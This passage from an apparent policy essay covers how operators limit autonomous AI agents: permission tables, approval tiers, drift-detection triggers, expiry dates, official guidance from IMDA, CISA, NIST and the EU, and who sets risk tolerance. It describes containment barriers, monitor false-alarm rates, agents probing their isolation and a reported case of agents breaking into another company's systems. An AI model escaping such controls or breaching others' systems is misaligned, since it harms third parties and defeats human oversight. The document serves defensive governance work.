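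Limits for each type of action avoid this. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table for security teams, with one row for every workflow in which an AI's mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions:

- how independently the AI may take each kind of action, on a scale of five levels
- who answers for what it does
- where a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action
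- what harm remains possible, and which safeguard limits it
- which events reopen the decision, and when the row expires

For example, an agent that removes phishing emails might read every mailbox freely but need approval to delete a message permanently. The table doesn't enforce these limits, so Zeltser wants each row enforced by permission settings or, where the tools can't do that, by a manual check. Even a written record would be progress for many teams. In a 2026 survey by the training company SANS that Zeltser cites, 39% of organisations said their security staff used generative AI informally, with no policy.

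The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the company Dayos applied this idea to its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
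|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Changes to accounting codes, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

The last row is a hard limit that Dayos plans to reconsider only as safeguards improve. The first row is more questionable because Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, but a reset for an impostor could expose data long before the next audit. The operator should judge whether someone can undo the consequences of an action, not just the action itself.

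Operators who use tiers or a table of actions still have to decide when to change a limit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends giving agents little access and autonomy at first, increasing both gradually, and reducing them after failures. It also recommends that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, and that any authority one agent passes to another expire.

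*Recursive Governance* describes such automatic triggers in more detail. An agent in its riskiest tier must first pass attack tests and provide at least 500 samples of its reasoning as a baseline. After that, the agent's status can change without human action if its reasoning drifts too far from the baseline, an agent it depends on fails, or the supplier changes the underlying model. Even 500 harmless samples would rule out only failure rates above 0.6%, so they are better suited to detecting change than to proving the agent is safe.

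Triggers also need careful calibration. In the same paper's simulations, a drift alarm set by a common method flagged about 90% of normally behaving agents in the riskiest tier. Staff who receive that many false alarms will soon ignore them or switch the trigger off.

An expiry date catches slow changes that set off no alarm, such as permissions built up over a year. The higher the risk, the sooner the date should come. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, asks for new permission to edit files in each session, but permission to run a command can last as long as the project. This seems backwards, since a command can do more damage than an edit, although CodeBuddy asks again if a command looks suspicious. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, is stricter with its payroll agent. Each month, a director issues a new authorisation that lists the employee records the agent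 may use and caps the total payment.

The company could combine all three forms for its coding agent. A fixed rule would deny the agent production credentials. A table would let it read and edit files freely on the isolated machine but require approval to release a fix. The agent's horizon would start at 10 steps and rise to 33 after 300 attempts on the barrier without a breach. It would return to 10 whenever the model changed, the agent probed its isolation or 90 days passed without a renewal. The company should need evidence to raise the horizon but only a reason for doubt to lower it. A good record at 10 steps is weak evidence about runs of 100, so every stage also needs its own tests.

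### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance matches most of this procedure but leaves out the tolerance. Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to its digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework's May version lists factors that affect the impact of a failure, such as access to sensitive data and reversibility, and factors that affect its likelihood, such as autonomy and task complexity. It calls for human approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. One of its examples of an unusual action is a delivery route twice as long as the median.

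IMDA also wants operators to check whether human approval still works by tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. If no approver can be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. The organisation then decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

The six agencies' guidance, announced on 1 May by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), is stricter. Under it, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. The operator or designer, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre would accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but also wants a person to approve when they are high. The guidance doesn't define "low-risk" with a number, so two organisations could interpret it very differently.

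The main framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It sets out how organisations can govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but explicitly doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. The FAIR Institute finds it useful for organising a company's processes but says it lacks the technical detail that autonomous agents need. For that detail, the six agencies refer operators to NIST's separate guidance on "zero trust", an approach to security in which a system checks each request for access instead of trusting whoever is already inside.

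Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it probably wouldn't cover the bug-fixing agent. It requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article's only numerical requirement is for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

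Work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, comes closer to a numerical tolerance. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do before stronger safeguards apply. They want companies to define risk thresholds but base most decisions on capability thresholds for now, because risk estimates are still unreliable. An operator of agents could likewise set a tolerance for harm, then turn it into rules that are easier to check, such as limiting any model that can break out of a standard virtual machine to a horizon of 10 steps.

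| Guidance | Status | Numbers it gives | Who sets the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Voluntary | Examples only, such as a route twice the median length | The organisation |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Advice | None | The organisation, within "low-risk" tasks |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | None | The organisation |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems | Two people for biometric matches | The article sets none |
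| Koessler and colleagues | Research proposal | No standard tolerance | Companies now, ultimately regulators |

An operator looking for an official value of ε will therefore not find one here.

### Who sets the tolerance when others bear the harm

A company that sets its own tolerance will usually count only its own losses. Suppose a better barrier costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an escape from 5% to 1%. An escape would cost the company $100,000 and other firms $900,000. The barrier saves the company an average of $4,000 a year, so it doesn't seem worth buying. When the other firms' losses are included, the average saving is $40,000 a year, twice what the barrier costs.

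Nagaraj and Lee find the same gap in their model of institutions whose agents can spread harm to one another. Each institution spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far the harm can spread. Nagaraj and Lee see this as a case for regulation.

Making operators pay for the damage they cause would partly close the gap. But a small firm can't pay for a loss larger than its assets, and a victim may struggle to prove whose agent was responsible. Liability therefore works best for harms that are moderate and easy to trace.

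Consent can settle some of the remaining cases. IMDA suggests letting users set some boundaries, for example by requiring approval for purchases above an amount they choose. A business customer could negotiate a limit in its contract. Neither option protects people or companies outside the agreement. For example, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026.

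A regulator is the most legitimate body to set the tolerance for harm to strangers, as Koessler and colleagues argue for frontier AI. Because a regulator can't verify a claimed risk of one in a million any better than the company can, it should turn its tolerance into requirements that an inspector can check, such as no open internet access for agents that can find security flaws. Where no such requirements exist, the operator should at least count other people's losses at full value when it compares costs, and give the final decision to someone who doesn't benefit from letting the agent run longer.
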